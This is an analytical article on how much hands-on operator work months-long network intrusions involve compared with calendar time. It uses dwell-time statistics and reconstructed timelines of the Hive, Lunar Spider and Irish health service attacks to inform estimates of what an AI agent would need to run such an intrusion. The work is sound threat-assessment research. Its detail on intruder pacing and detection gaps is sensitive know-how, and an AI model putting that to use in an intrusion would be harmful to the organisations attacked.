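# Active operator effort and elapsed time in months-long network intrusions

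## What counts as effort and what counts as elapsed time in an intrusion

A network intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computers, usually for theft, extortion, espionage or sabotage. Some intrusions are over within hours, and others last for months. Public accounts of the long ones usually give their length in calendar days, which doesn't measure how much work the intruders did. A two-month intrusion could involve one person working a few evenings or a staff of ten working full time.

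The difference between effort and elapsed time matters for judging what an AI system would need to run such an intrusion. Researchers commonly measure the abilities of AI models in hours of human work, while people who describe AI attacks tend to speak of weeks and months.

### The stages of an intrusion and who carries them out

Most long intrusions go through similar stages. The intruder first gets in, for instance with a stolen password or through a flaw in internet-facing software, and then finds out which machines exist, who administers them and where the valuable data is. The first foothold seldom comes with enough rights to reach that data, so the intruder looks for a way to gain an administrator's privileges and then spreads to more machines. Finally, the intruder carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying files out, encrypting them for ransom or damaging equipment.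 The order isn't strict, because the intruder has to explore again after reaching each new machine.

A good deal of the work in an intrusion happens outside the victim's network. *The 4th in the 5th* (2017), an essay from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, divides an operation into planning, preparation, execution, escape and evasion, and exploitation, where the attacker gets some value out of it. Planning and most preparation take place before anyone touches the victim's network. Advanced attackers sometimes build a copy of that network in a laboratory and script the whole attack against it. This makes the real attack very fast and reduces their hours inside the network, but it may well increase their total work.

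One person can do all of this, but in ransomware cases criminals often split the work. An access broker breaks into networks and sells the access to an affiliate, who carries out the attack with a ransomware group's software for a share of the ransom. This handover can add calendar time without adding work, because the access may lie unused until the broker finds a buyer. A state agency may instead employ its own developers, operators and analysts.

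### Elapsed time, active time, active share and labour

Elapsed time is the calendar time from the first unauthorised access to the end of the intrusion. Dwell time, which incident responders usually publish in days, runs only from first compromise to detection.

Active time is harder to pin down. It rests on hands-on-keyboard activity, meaning actions that an operator directs live inside the victim's network, as opposed to actions that software performs unattended. A continuous stretch of such activity, bounded by gaps longer than a stated threshold, is an active session. Active time is the total length of all active sessions, with overlapping sessions counted once. Labour covers more: the person-hours that everyone involved spends on the campaign, including work outside the victim's network. If the sessions occupy the intervals S₁ to Sₙ, the elapsed time is T, and person j works hⱼ hours,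 then:

- active time A = length of (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)
- active share = A / T
- labour L = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ

Measured active time depends on the threshold, which is the longest gap allowed between actions in the same session. If an operator acts at 9:00, 9:20, 10:10 and 10:25, a 30-minute threshold gives two sessions totaling 35 minutes, while a one-hour threshold gives one session of 85 minutes. An active time reported without its threshold is therefore hard to compare with any other.

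Active time and labour differ when operators work at the same time. If one operator works from 14:00 to 16:00 and a colleague from 15:00 to 17:00, active time is three hours and labour is four person-hours. Labour can therefore exceed elapsed time, while the active share of elapsed time can never exceed 100%.

The measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical intrusion lasting 60 days, about 43 of them working days, the operators spend 30 hours in active sessions. A team of ten people supports them, working eight-hour days on the campaign throughout.

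| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 60 days × 24 hours | 1,440 hours |
| Active time | total length of active sessions | 30 hours |
| Active share | 30 / 1,440 | about 2% |
| Labour | 10 people × 8 hours × 43 days | 3,440 person-hours |

In this intrusion, the team's labour in person-hours is more than twice the number of elapsed hours, although operators were active in the network for only about 2% of the elapsed time. Both figures are correct because labour also includes work outside the network. The team could have spent that time writing tools, choosing targets, reading stolen documents or sitting in meetings.

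An operator who worked full-time on an intrusion for two months would work 43 eight-hour days, or 344 hours, which is an active share of about 24% of the elapsed time. An active share of 2% is therefore roughly one-twelfth of a full-time job.

### Effort as a measure of security

The proposal to count an attacker's effort instead of calendar time is more than thirty years old. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) made it in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, drawing on reliability engineering, where engineers estimate, for example, the probability that a device will run for a given time without failing. They wanted similar estimates for security. The official rating schemes of the day graded a system by its safeguards and design, and a high grade did not guarantee that the system would resist attacks better.

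Reliability engineers choose their time variable with some care. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, they may count the demands on it instead of days, and for software they often count only the time the program runs. The choice is harder for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can go without a breach indefinitely, so a year without one is poor evidence of strength. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time with effort.

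They used "effort" broadly. It could include money, skill, experience and elapsed time, as well as studying the target off-line or practising on another system. Their example of a bribe shows why hours alone are not enough to measure it, since making the offer takes a moment and the chance of success depends on the sum. Effort in this sense is broader than both labour and active time, though closer to labour.

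The mathematics comes from reliability theory. Let E be the effort an attacker needs to reach the next breach. The security function R(e) = P(E > e) is the probability that the system survives effort e. The hazard rate h(e) = f(e) / R(e), where f is the probability density of E, measures the risk of a breach in the next small increment of effort, given that none has happened so far. Attackers presumably try their most promising ideas first, which makes the hazard rate fall as effort accumulates. They also learn from failure, which makes it rise. If the two effects cancel out, the hazard rate is a constant λ and R(e) = exp(−λe). Littlewood and colleagues left the question of which effect is stronger to experiment.

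To estimate the risk of a breach over the next year, a system's owner has to convert effort into calendar time. This requires knowing how breaches depend on effort and how effort accumulates over time. The 1993 paper dealt only with the first, and described the second as hard to determine and very dependent on circumstances. Any attempt to find the working hours in a long intrusion is a study of the second.

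Another of their open questions is whether the hours of separate attackers can simply be added together. If attackers work independently, spend efforts e₁, …, eₙ and each face the same constant λ, the probability that the system survives them all is exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ)), which depends only on the total. Ten attackers with three hours each would then be as likely to breach the system as one attacker with thirty. Littlewood and colleagues called this a very naive approach and asked whether a system might instead succumb to accumulated knowledge. A staged intrusion looks much more like the second case, because someone who takes over at hour 27 without knowing what the previous 26 hours revealed has to repeat part of the work.

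### Experiments that recorded working time

Littlewood and Brocklehurst soon joined two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg to see whether effort could be measured in practice. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) let final-year engineering students attack a university system of 22 workstations and a shared file server while other people kept using it. The students were legitimate users who had to work alone and report the time they spent on each attack, both on and off the system.

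Under the experiment's plan, each attacker would do at least 3 to 5 days of effective work over 2 to 4 calendar weeks. At eight hours a day, that is 24 to 40 hours of work in 336 to 672 hours of elapsed time, or between about 4% and 12%. The experiment actually ran for seven weeks, and thirteen students submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first days. By early March, activity was so low that the experimenter announced a closing date to revive it.

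The hours were hard to add up. Some effort was working time, such as reading manuals or searching through files. In other attacks, a student prepared a program, left it running and checked on it occasionally. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations, or about 528 machine-hours. Students also set up attacks that the team called "dormant", which took effect only when another user triggered them. The system logged more than 73,000 commands and programs from the attackers, but software launched most of them automatically, so counting logged actions would have greatly overstated the hands-on work.

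The students' own reports, by contrast, understated effort, because some students entered only the time they spent interacting with the system and left out planning. Although the students were cooperating and had purpose-made forms, many gave no dates, so Olovsson and colleagues could not examine effort as a function of calendar time.

Further work at Chalmers produced a model of how an attack proceeds. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) drew on an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity. A journal article followed, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997). The model has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and owe more to luck than to intent. Success is considerably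 more likely in the standard attack phase, then becomes less likely in the innovative phase, when attackers have to devise their own methods.

Within the standard phase, the times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution, which implies a constant λ. An attacker who has worked for six hours since the last breach should therefore expect to work as long for the next one as an attacker who has just begun. This gives some support to the simple formula in which only total effort counts, but only while attackers are working through known methods.

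*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) cites Jonsson's experiments, in which a team of two non-professionals took an average of about 4 hours per breach. McQueen and colleagues could not tell whether this was the team's combined labour or the active time of each member, so the labour per breach could be about 4 or 8 person-hours.

*A Taxonomy and Overview of Information Security Experiments* (Jonsson and Janczewski, 1997) describes a university exercise of much the same design, with 40 to 80 hours of work over about four weeks, or 6% to 12% of the elapsed time. Such percentages are weak evidence about criminals or spies, because students fit the work around their courses and, in the pilot, some lost interest once they controlled the file server, which is roughly when a real intruder's work on a network would start to be useful.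 The experiments do show that a breach can take a few hours of work in a campaign that lasts for weeks.

### How time crept back in

Later modellers took up the idea of effort but often returned to time as the unit. Houmb and Sallhammar (2005), in *Modeling system integrity of a security critical system using Colored Petri Nets*, report that Ortalo and Deswarte followed Littlewood's proposal and expressed security as mean effort to security failure. Houmb and Sallhammar used mean time to a breach instead.

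McQueen and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, were explicit about what the return to time assumes. Their time-to-compromise measures an attacker's effort on the condition that the attacker spends it uniformly. Their own model shows how much hangs on that condition. When an attacker has a working method ready, the model allows 8 hours, one working day. When no known weakness will do, the attacker must find a new one or wait for someone else to publish it, and the expected time in days is

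t = (V/AM − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

where AM/V is the fraction of weaknesses that an attacker of that skill can exploit, 30.42 days is the average interval between new weaknesses, and 5.8 days is the average time until a method of exploiting one appears. For an expert, who can exploit all of them, t is about 21 days. For a novice, who can exploit 15%, it is about 193 days. Those days might be full of research, or the attacker might have spent nearly all of them waiting for news. The metric gives the same number either way. It remains in use, and Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, have updated it for industrial equipment.

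### Working hours and AI attack scenarios

The same confusion of units can arise with AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, while a scenario in which an AI agent occupies a network for two months is measured in calendar time. Comparing the two requires a conversion, and the result depends largely on which conversion is used. The invented intrusion above is 1,440 hours long by the clock, 344 hours as a full-time job for one person, and 30 hours by active time. The largest figure is 48 times the smallest, a difference of between five and six doublings in time horizon.

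The right figure depends on which work the AI would take over. If people do the planning and the AI only operates inside the network, active time is a natural starting point. If the AI has to replace the whole team, labour is the better guide to the amount of work, although no one on a ten-person team did all 3,440 hours as a single task.

Neither active time nor elapsed time measures coherence, which here means keeping to a goal over a long series of actions while maintaining an accurate picture of the situation. Thirty hours scattered over sixty days may demand more coherence than thirty hours in a row. Recorded Future considers changes in the victim's network a greater threat to an intruder's continued access than the defenders' tools. A replacement machine won't have the intruder's software on it, and new monitoring may appear without warning. An operator who comes back after two idle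 weeks has to find out what has changed before doing anything else. Elapsed time can therefore exaggerate how much sustained work an intrusion takes, while active time alone may leave out part of what makes that work difficult.

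## What dwell-time statistics measure

Most public figures on the length of intrusions are dwell times. Companies that investigate break-ins for clients publish each year's median. Defenders use these medians to judge how quickly they catch intruders, but the medians are much less useful for estimating how long the intruders spent working.

### How responders set the start and the end

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, counts dwell time in days from the earliest event investigators can attribute to the attacker. In its analysis of intrusions that pass from one group to another, Mandiant separates the "earliest activity", which may be no more than malware arriving on an employee's computer, from the "earliest interactive activity", when someone starts exploring the network or moving between machines. In one ransomware case from 2025,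 the two were nearly two hours apart, and the gap can be much longer when an access broker has to find a buyer. Dwell time counted from the earliest activity may therefore include an initial period when no one is actively working in the network.

Sources agree less on when dwell time ends. *Dwell time declining* (2024), an article from Barracuda, another security company, says it can end when the victim detects the intruder, when the intruder finishes and withdraws, or when the intruder does something conspicuous, most often deploying ransomware. Barracuda treats dwell time as the period in which the intruder keeps access, so a quiet withdrawal ends it. Mandiant counts until detection, so an intruder who copies some files and leaves unnoticed has no dwell time in its statistics until somebody finds the traces.

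When a ransom note reveals an intrusion, the attacker has chosen the moment of detection. The attacker has usually encrypted the files by then, so the dwell time covers nearly the whole operation inside the network. When defenders discover the intrusion themselves, the dwell time depends on their monitoring as well as the intruder's stealth. The intruder could have been an hour from finishing or planning to stay for years.

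Extortion without encryption complicates dwell-time measurement because the demand can arrive long after the intruders finish their work. In August 2025, criminals broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software, and they sent their extortion emails in September. If responders count dwell time up to the email, it includes weeks in which the intruders may have done nothing in the network.

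### Mandiant's figures

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 and 10 in 2023. It varied a good deal with who raised the alarm:

| Who raised the alarm | Share of all cases | Median, all cases | Share of ransomware cases | Median, ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 9 days | 41% | 12 days |
| An outside body, such as the police | 34% | 25 days | 15% | 8 days |
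| The attacker | 14% | 7 days | 44% | 5 days |
| All | 100% | 14 days | 100% | 9 days |

Mandiant describes the 25 days for outside warnings as a significant increase from 11 days in 2024. But *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave 26 days for outside warnings in 2024. The 11-day figure probably comes from an older category that also includes notices from attackers. If so, outside warnings arrived about equally late in both years.

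The ransomware column looks odd at first. One would expect discovery by defenders to shorten an intrusion, yet the cases they discovered had a median of 12 days, against five for those that the attackers announced. Selection may explain this. Let X be the time a ransomware crew needs before it can announce itself, and Y the time until someone else would notice the crew. The recorded dwell time is then

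D = min(X, Y)

and the crew gets to announce itself only if X < Y. If X and Y are independent, fast crews are overrepresented among those that finish, while slow crews are more likely to be still at work when someone notices them. Five days is then too short as an estimate of how long a ransomware attack takes when nobody interferes. The overall median of nine days is too short as well, because D can never exceed X. The ransomware numbers may also be fragile. The shares by source and the spread of dwell times both fit a sample of 27 cases or a small multiple of it, so some of the medians may rest on fewer than ten cases.

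Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 146 in 2015, 78 in 2018, 24 in 2020 and a low of 10 in 2023. Better detection explains part of the fall, since victims found 6% of the intrusions themselves in 2011 and 52% in 2025. But attackers changed too. According to Barracuda, a ransomware attack lasts days or weeks at most, and it ends with an announcement, so a larger share of ransomware cases lowers the median even if defenders get no faster. The attackers also seem to have sped up. *The song remains the same* (2023), a report from the British security company Sophos, put the median for ransomware at five days and attributed the fall to the attackers' practice and their knowledge that detection had improved. The drop from 146 days to 14 therefore doesn't mean that intruders now do a tenth of the work.

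The recent rise is at least partly due to case mix. In 2025, the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered, double the previous year's share. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement of the new figures, suggests that the higher median reflects growing sophistication in evading defences. The full report puts more weight on the number of espionage and IT-worker cases, which could raise the median even if no intruder stayed longer than before. The regional figures also suggest that case mix matters, since in a single year the median rose from 6 to 15 days in Asia and the Pacific but fell from 27 to 20 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

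### Why Sophos has a much lower median

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers nearly the same period, from November 2024 to October 2025, and gives a median dwell time of three days for 661 cases, less than a quarter of Mandiant's median.

Part of the difference comes from the services the two companies sell. About 69% of Sophos's cases came from managed detection, in which its analysts watch a client's network continuously and step in when something looks wrong. The median dwell time in those cases was two days. It was five days in the rest, which came from incident response, where a client calls for help with an intrusion. Mandiant's investigations are closer to incident response. A year earlier, Sophos's overall median had fallen from four days to two because, SecurityBrief UK reported, the company had added managed-detection cases to its data.

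That still leaves Sophos's figure at five days and Mandiant's at 14. Sophos's clients are mostly small. Of the organisations in its data, 84% have fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than half have 250 or fewer. A small network takes less time to search, and a small manufacturer is presumably of less interest to a foreign intelligence service than the technology and financial firms that Mandiant most often helps. Mandiant also limits its statistics to targeted attacks, whereas Sophos's cases include many hijacked business email accounts. The number of these cases quadrupled in 2025. Sophos suspects the increase was largely because it had started to sell investigations by the hour, which made it affordable for clients to look into minor incidents.

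Differences in the type of attack can't account for the whole gap between Sophos's and Mandiant's medians. Sophos's longest median, six days, was for incident-response cases without ransomware. Mandiant's median for cases without ransomware is between 8 and 30 days, and even its ransomware median is nine days. The published medians don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from client size and how much from stealthier intruders.

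### Shorter clocks for the opening hours

Both companies' medians cover the whole period up to detection, while other measures stop at an earlier milestone. Sophos measures the time from entry to the intruder's first attempt on the Active Directory server, which manages the accounts and permissions of a Windows network. An intruder who controls that server can reach most other machines. The median time was 3.4 hours in the 2026 report, down from 11 hours a year earlier.

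CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reports a shorter interval called breakout time, the period between first access and the first movement to another machine. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, hardly enough time for a person to look around and choose a target, so the intruder probably relied mostly on software or careful preparation.

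These measures cover the start of an intrusion, when the intruder has to secure access before someone cuts it off. They come closer to measuring hands-on work than dwell time does because there is less room for waiting, but they still measure elapsed time. If a stolen password gives an intruder access at midnight and the intruder first tries the Active Directory server at 3:24, the 3.4 hours could be continuous effort, or three hours of sleep followed by 24 minutes of work.

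A fast start also doesn't mean that the rest of the intrusion proceeds at the same pace. In Sophos's cases, data theft came about 79 hours after the start of the attack and just under two hours before detection. The first attempt on the Active Directory server came at 3.4 hours, which leaves roughly 75 hours between that attempt and the theft. This gap is only a rough guide, since the two figures need not come from the same cases. The figures also don't show whether the intruders spent those three days searching for files or spent much of the time asleep, busy with other victims or waiting for the victim's staff to go home.

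### Which way the biases push

Each year's dwell-time data leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet, and the missing intruders are likely to include some of the most patient ones. This lowers the published median. Better detection can therefore raise the median for a while, as defenders discover intrusions that began years ago, which may explain some of the increase in 2025. A smaller bias raises the median. Companies have little reason to call in an outside investigator when their own software stops an intruder within minutes, so many of the shortest intrusions never enter the data.

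When records of the original entry are missing, investigators date the intrusion from the oldest surviving trace, which usually makes the measured dwell time too short. Mandiant's clearest example is BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a suspected Chinese espionage group hid on network equipment and other systems that ordinary security software doesn't cover. The average dwell time in these cases was 393 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90, so the average is better read as a minimum. Some intruders also delete the logs themselves. Sophos found firewalls that kept records for seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. It had to leave six of 232 cases out of its 2023 analysis because there was too little evidence to set a date.

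Detection also cuts campaigns short, so dwell time underestimates how long a campaign would last if left alone. This bias matters most for espionage, where the intruder usually wants to stay. The 122 days in Mandiant's data are the time until somebody noticed, and the spies may have intended to remain for several years. Dwell time can also underestimate how long the actual intrusion lasted, because an intruder may keep working after detection. In one of Sophos's cases, the victim was slow to reset stolen passwords and close open sessions, and the attacker sent a third wave of phishing emails nearly a week after the earlier ones.

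The use of medians lowers the headline figure further. A median is a sensible summary of a typical case, but it is unaffected by how long the longest cases are. Mandiant's distribution for 2025 has a long tail:

| Dwell time | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| One week or less | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% |
| More than 6 months, up to 1 year | 5.6% |
| More than 1 year, up to 5 years | 5.8% |
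| 5 years or more | 0.2% |

About 38% of the intrusions went undetected for more than a month, including about 22% of the ransomware cases. Even if every intrusion had lasted only the minimum for its band, with zero days for those in the first row, the mean would be about 45 days, more than three times the 14-day median. Months-long intrusions are a substantial minority of Mandiant's cases, and the median reflects them poorly. Some criminals stay that long, as spies do. In Asia and the Pacific, Mandiant found criminals who studied a victim for months before diverting a payment.

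### The limits dwell time sets on working time

Despite these faults, dwell time limits how long the operators can have been active before detection, provided responders have dated the entry correctly. A dwell time of 14 days allows at most 336 hours of active time. This limit is most useful when detection comes from a ransom note, because the operators normally have little work left to do inside the network after that. If the note appears five days after entry, they did nearly all of that work in at most 120 hours.

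Dwell time sets an upper limit on how long operators were active, but for longer intrusions that limit is too high to be of much use, and it does not hold if the record of the true start has been lost. Dwell time sets no comparable lower limit, since an intruder could need only a few minutes of hands-on work in a year. It also does not limit total labour, which can exceed elapsed time.

Intrusions with the same dwell time can involve very different amounts of active time, as the two groups with a median of 122 days illustrate. Over that period, a fraudulent IT worker who logged in for eight hours every working day would spend about 700 hours in the network, or 24% of the elapsed time, although much of that might go on the job itself. A spy who logged in for one hour a week to collect new email would spend about 17 hours, or 0.6% of the elapsed time, which is about a fortieth of the IT worker's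 total.

Sophos's 2023 analysis gives some reason to doubt that longer intrusions involve proportionally more work. It compared 85 attacks that lasted five days or less with 141 that lasted longer. Ransomware attacks were split about evenly between the two groups, and the attackers used largely the same methods in both. Of the 20 built-in Windows programs that attackers abused most often, 90% appeared on both lists. The slower attacks involved more attempts to copy data out and more use of remote-access tools, so at least some of the extra days probably contained extra work. But Sophos compared which tools and techniques left traces in each case, so an attacker who used a network scanner once would look the same as one who used it for a week.

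## Finding the active hours in incident timelines

Dwell time is a poor guide to how many hours the operators of a long intrusion worked. A better estimate can be built from the individual events that investigators recover from the victim's computers. Some investigators publish these events in enough detail for readers to work out roughly when the operators were busy and when they were away.

### From events to sessions

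The calculation has five steps:

1. List every event that has a timestamp, from the first unauthorised access to the end of the intrusion.
2. Keep the events that an operator directed. Set aside those that software performed unattended and those that belong to someone else, such as the victim's staff or an unrelated attacker.
3. Choose a threshold and join the remaining events into sessions.
4. Add up the lengths of the sessions.
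5. Divide the total by the elapsed time.

If the log is complete and g₁, g₂, …, gₖ are the gaps between successive operator events, the active time at a threshold τ is

A(τ) = the sum of all gaps gᵢ that are no longer than τ

A higher threshold can only bring in more gaps, so the active time never falls as τ rises.

The second step takes the most judgement. Starting a large file transfer may take an operator five minutes, while the transfer runs unattended for hours. In the intrusion described in The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* (2025), the intruder ran the same query for stored passwords four times. The analysts attributed three of the queries to someone working in a remote-desktop session and the fourth to a script. Someone presumably had to launch the script too, so the fourth query also reflects some human attention, though perhaps very little.

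Published accounts rarely list every event. They tend to describe a stretch of work, perhaps with a start time, and then a pause. For such accounts, the formula becomes

A(τ) = D + G(τ) + n × b

where D is the total length of the stretches whose length is known, G(τ) is the total length of the pauses no longer than τ, n is the number of stretches of unknown length, and b is an allowance for each of those. The estimates below use allowances of 10, 45 and 90 minutes. The 10 minutes is simply a low guess, and the other two are close to the lengths of the sessions in the next case.

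### A small case with known session lengths

*Managing Attack Surface*, a case study by the American security company Huntress, contains almost all the information the method requires. An intruder with access to a database server tried to plant a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. Antivirus software kept removing the files, and the intruder never got one to work.

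Huntress reports about two and a quarter hours of attempts over two days. The activity began at 20:17 on the first day and lasted a little less than 46 minutes, then resumed at 18:27 on the second day and lasted about an hour and a half. Active time was therefore about 10% of the 23 hours 40 minutes that elapsed from start to finish.

The sessions were more than 21 hours apart, so thresholds of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours all give the same total active time if neither session contained a pause of more than 15 minutes. A mistake about which events were the intruder's would change the total more. On the second afternoon, the server recorded a dozen failed logins over about an hour and a half, starting at 14:44. Huntress judged them unlikely to be the intruder's. An analyst who included them would get 3 hours 46 minutes with either of the shorter thresholds, or 16% of the elapsed time.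 The four-hour threshold would also join them to the evening session, bringing the total to about six hours, or 25%.

Even in this case, the start of the intrusion is uncertain. The server recorded failed logins but not successful ones, and almost 11 months of earlier records contained no failures. The intruder therefore probably already had the password and could have logged in before the first known session. An earlier start would lengthen the elapsed time and, unless the earlier visits were long, lower the active share.

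### The 61-hour Hive intrusion

The DFIR Report's *From ScreenConnect to Hive Ransomware in 61 hours* covers an intrusion of October 2022 in which the operator went quiet several times. It started when an employee ran a malicious file that installed remote-access software. The work that followed breaks down like this:

| Time since entry | What the operator did | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 to 1:22 | Explored the first computer and installed a second remote-control tool | 22 minutes |
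| | Pause | 45 minutes |
| From 2:07 | Spread to a server | Unknown |
| | Pause | About 20 minutes |
| Later on day 1 | Spread to more machines | Unknown |
| | Pause until the next day | Unknown |
| Day 2 | Collected passwords from several servers | Unknown |
| | Pause | "Another few hours" |
| Later on day 2 | Installed new remote-control software and explored further | Unknown |
| | Pause until the next day | Unknown |
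| Early on day 3 | Listed the network's computers | Unknown |
| | Pause until late in the day | Unknown |
| Late on day 3 | Looked through file shares and backups | Unknown |
| 59:00 to 60:00 | Copied files out, scanned the network and changed an administrator's password | 1 hour |
| | No described activity | 1 hour |
| From 61:00 | Deployed the ransomware | Unknown |

The clock times come from The DFIR Report or follow directly from times it gives. The known stretches add up to 1 hour 22 minutes, and seven stretches have no known length. If the "few hours" on the second day were three, and the longer pauses all exceeded four hours, the active time is:

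| Threshold | 10 minutes per unknown stretch | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 hours (4%) | 6.6 hours (11%) | 11.9 hours (19%) |
| 1 hour | 4.6 hours (8%) | 8.7 hours (14%) | 14.0 hours (22%) |
| 4 hours | 7.6 hours (12%) | 11.7 hours (19%) | 17.0 hours (27%) |

All of these totals are estimates, and none comes from The DFIR Report. The percentages are shares of the 61 hours plus the final stretch. Raising the threshold from 15 minutes to four hours adds about five hours to the total, while raising the allowance from 10 to 90 minutes adds more than nine. The threshold therefore matters less here than the missing session lengths, which are probably in the original logs.

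The published times are also slightly inconsistent. The case summary gives an hour's pause on the first day, but the detailed times imply 45 minutes. The summary also puts the ransomware about three hours after the data theft began, while the detailed times imply two. Using the longer figures would add a little over an hour to the active time.

There is good evidence that a person was at the keyboard for at least part of this time. The operator made typing errors while setting up the data theft and browsed folders on the file server at about the time they were being copied. The operator also tried to spread the ransomware to every computer, but this failed because of a setting put in the wrong place, so the ransomware affected only the machines the operator encrypted by hand.

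The operator was active on all three days, so counting active days would make the operation look uninterrupted. With a one-hour threshold, the middle estimate is less than nine hours of work, or 14% of the elapsed time.

### The Lunar Spider intrusion

Longer intrusions can have whole weeks without any recorded work. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intrusion that began in May 2024 with malware linked to Lunar Spider, a Russian criminal group that specialises in gaining access to networks. The intruders kept their access for nearly two months before the defenders removed them, but the published account places hands-on work on only seven days:

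| Day | What the operators did | Stretches of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened a remote session about six hours after entry | 1 |
| 3 | Found an administrator's password in a leftover set-up file | 1 |
| 4 | Explored the network and, about an hour later, spread to several servers. After a five-hour break, tried to take over another server, then explored again 45 minutes later | 4 |
| 5 | Spread to two more servers and, about 12 hours later, replaced their software on the first computer | 2 |
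| 20 | Set up a transfer of files out of the network | 1 |
| 26 | Collected passwords from the backup server | 1 |
| 28 | Scanned the network | 1 |

None of the 11 stretches has a clear length. If "nearly two months" means 58 days, there were 51 quiet days, 30 of them after the last recorded hands-on work. Allowing 45 minutes per stretch gives 8.3 hours of active time with a 15-minute threshold and 10 hours with a threshold of one or four hours. The two longer thresholds give the same result because every pause was either an hour or less, or about five hours or more.

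The middle estimate of ten hours is about 0.7% of 58 days. Other combinations of threshold and allowance give estimates from 1.8 hours (0.1%) to 18.3 hours (1.3%). If the intrusion ended with the last hands-on work, on day 28, ten hours would be 1.5% of the elapsed time.

The file transfer on day 20 ran for 9 hours 46 minutes, almost as long as the middle estimate for all the hands-on work. The operators started it with a set of scripts and could then have left it running unattended. If they watched it the whole time, the highest estimate would rise to about 28 hours, or 2%.

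If the operators had worked around the clock on all seven active days, they would have been active for 168 hours, or 12% of the elapsed time. This upper limit is firmer because it does not depend on a guess about session lengths. The true percentage could be higher only if they also worked on days for which the investigators found no trace, or if the intrusion lasted less than 58 days.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

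In May 2021, criminals used Conti ransomware to encrypt much of the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review from PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). Its executive summary describes an attacker who continued to operate in the network over eight weeks, but its timeline shows that the activity was spread much less evenly than this suggests.

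On 18 March, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. Five days later, the attacker set up access that would survive a restart of the computer. On 31 March, antivirus software detected two common attack tools on the same machine but did not block them. The investigators found no significant activity in the 36 days from 1 April to 6 May. They attributed the first break-in and the later operation to different attackers, so a handover may explain part of the gap.

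From 7 May, there was evidence of activity every day. That Friday, the attacker explored the network, used highly privileged accounts for the first time and broke into more of the HSE's systems. The attacker reached three hospitals over the weekend, two more on Monday, one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday. On Wednesday and Thursday, the attacker browsed folders, opened files and packed them into archives. The ransomware ran at about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May. In total, the attacker had compromised 180 systems in eight organisations.

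The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) gives the time from infection to discovery as 57 days. The attacker was active on at most ten dates, not counting 18 March, when the employee rather than the attacker opened the file. Eight of those dates fell in the final week, about an eighth of the elapsed time.

PwC's daily summary doesn't include session times, so the hours can only be estimated within a wide range. One hour of work on each of the ten dates would total 10 hours, or 0.7% of the elapsed time. Twelve hours on each of the first nine dates, plus the hour after midnight on 14 May, would total 109 hours, or 8%. The upper limit, with work 24 hours a day on the first nine dates plus that same hour, is 217 hours, or 16%. Ten hours looks too low for an intrusion that compromised 180 systems, unless software did much of the work.

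These percentages apply to the HSE's network as a whole. For the last hospital on the list, the earliest evidence dates from 12 May, so at most 49 hours passed before the ransomware ran. The same attack reached the Department of Health, which had an intruder for about three days, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General. In a survey that treated each organisation as a separate victim, this one campaign would appear as several short, busy intrusions and one long, mostly quiet one.

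The start date is also debatable. The investigators found malware infections on other HSE computers dating back to 24 November 2020, but no evidence that these contributed to the ransomware attack. Counting from that date would triple the elapsed time to 171 days.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Elapsed time | Active days | Quiet days | Active hours | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
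| Huntress reverse shell | 23.7 hours | 2 | 0 | About 2.3, from reported session lengths | 10% |
| Hive | 61 hours | 3 | 0 | About 9 (estimated range 2.5 to 17) | 14% (4% to 27%) |
| Lunar Spider | About 58 days | 7 | 51 | About 10 (estimated range 2 to 18) | 0.7% (0.1% to 1.3%) |
| Irish health service | 57 days | 10 | 48 | Estimated range 10 to 109 | 0.7% to 8% |

The Lunar Spider intrusion lasted about 23 times as long as the Hive intrusion, but the middle estimates of active time are nearly equal. This is partly because the method assumes the same duration for every stretch of activity whose length is unknown. But the published accounts also describe a similar number of stretches, 11 for Lunar Spider and nine for Hive. Unless the Lunar Spider operators worked in far longer stretches, they were inactive for most of the extra time.

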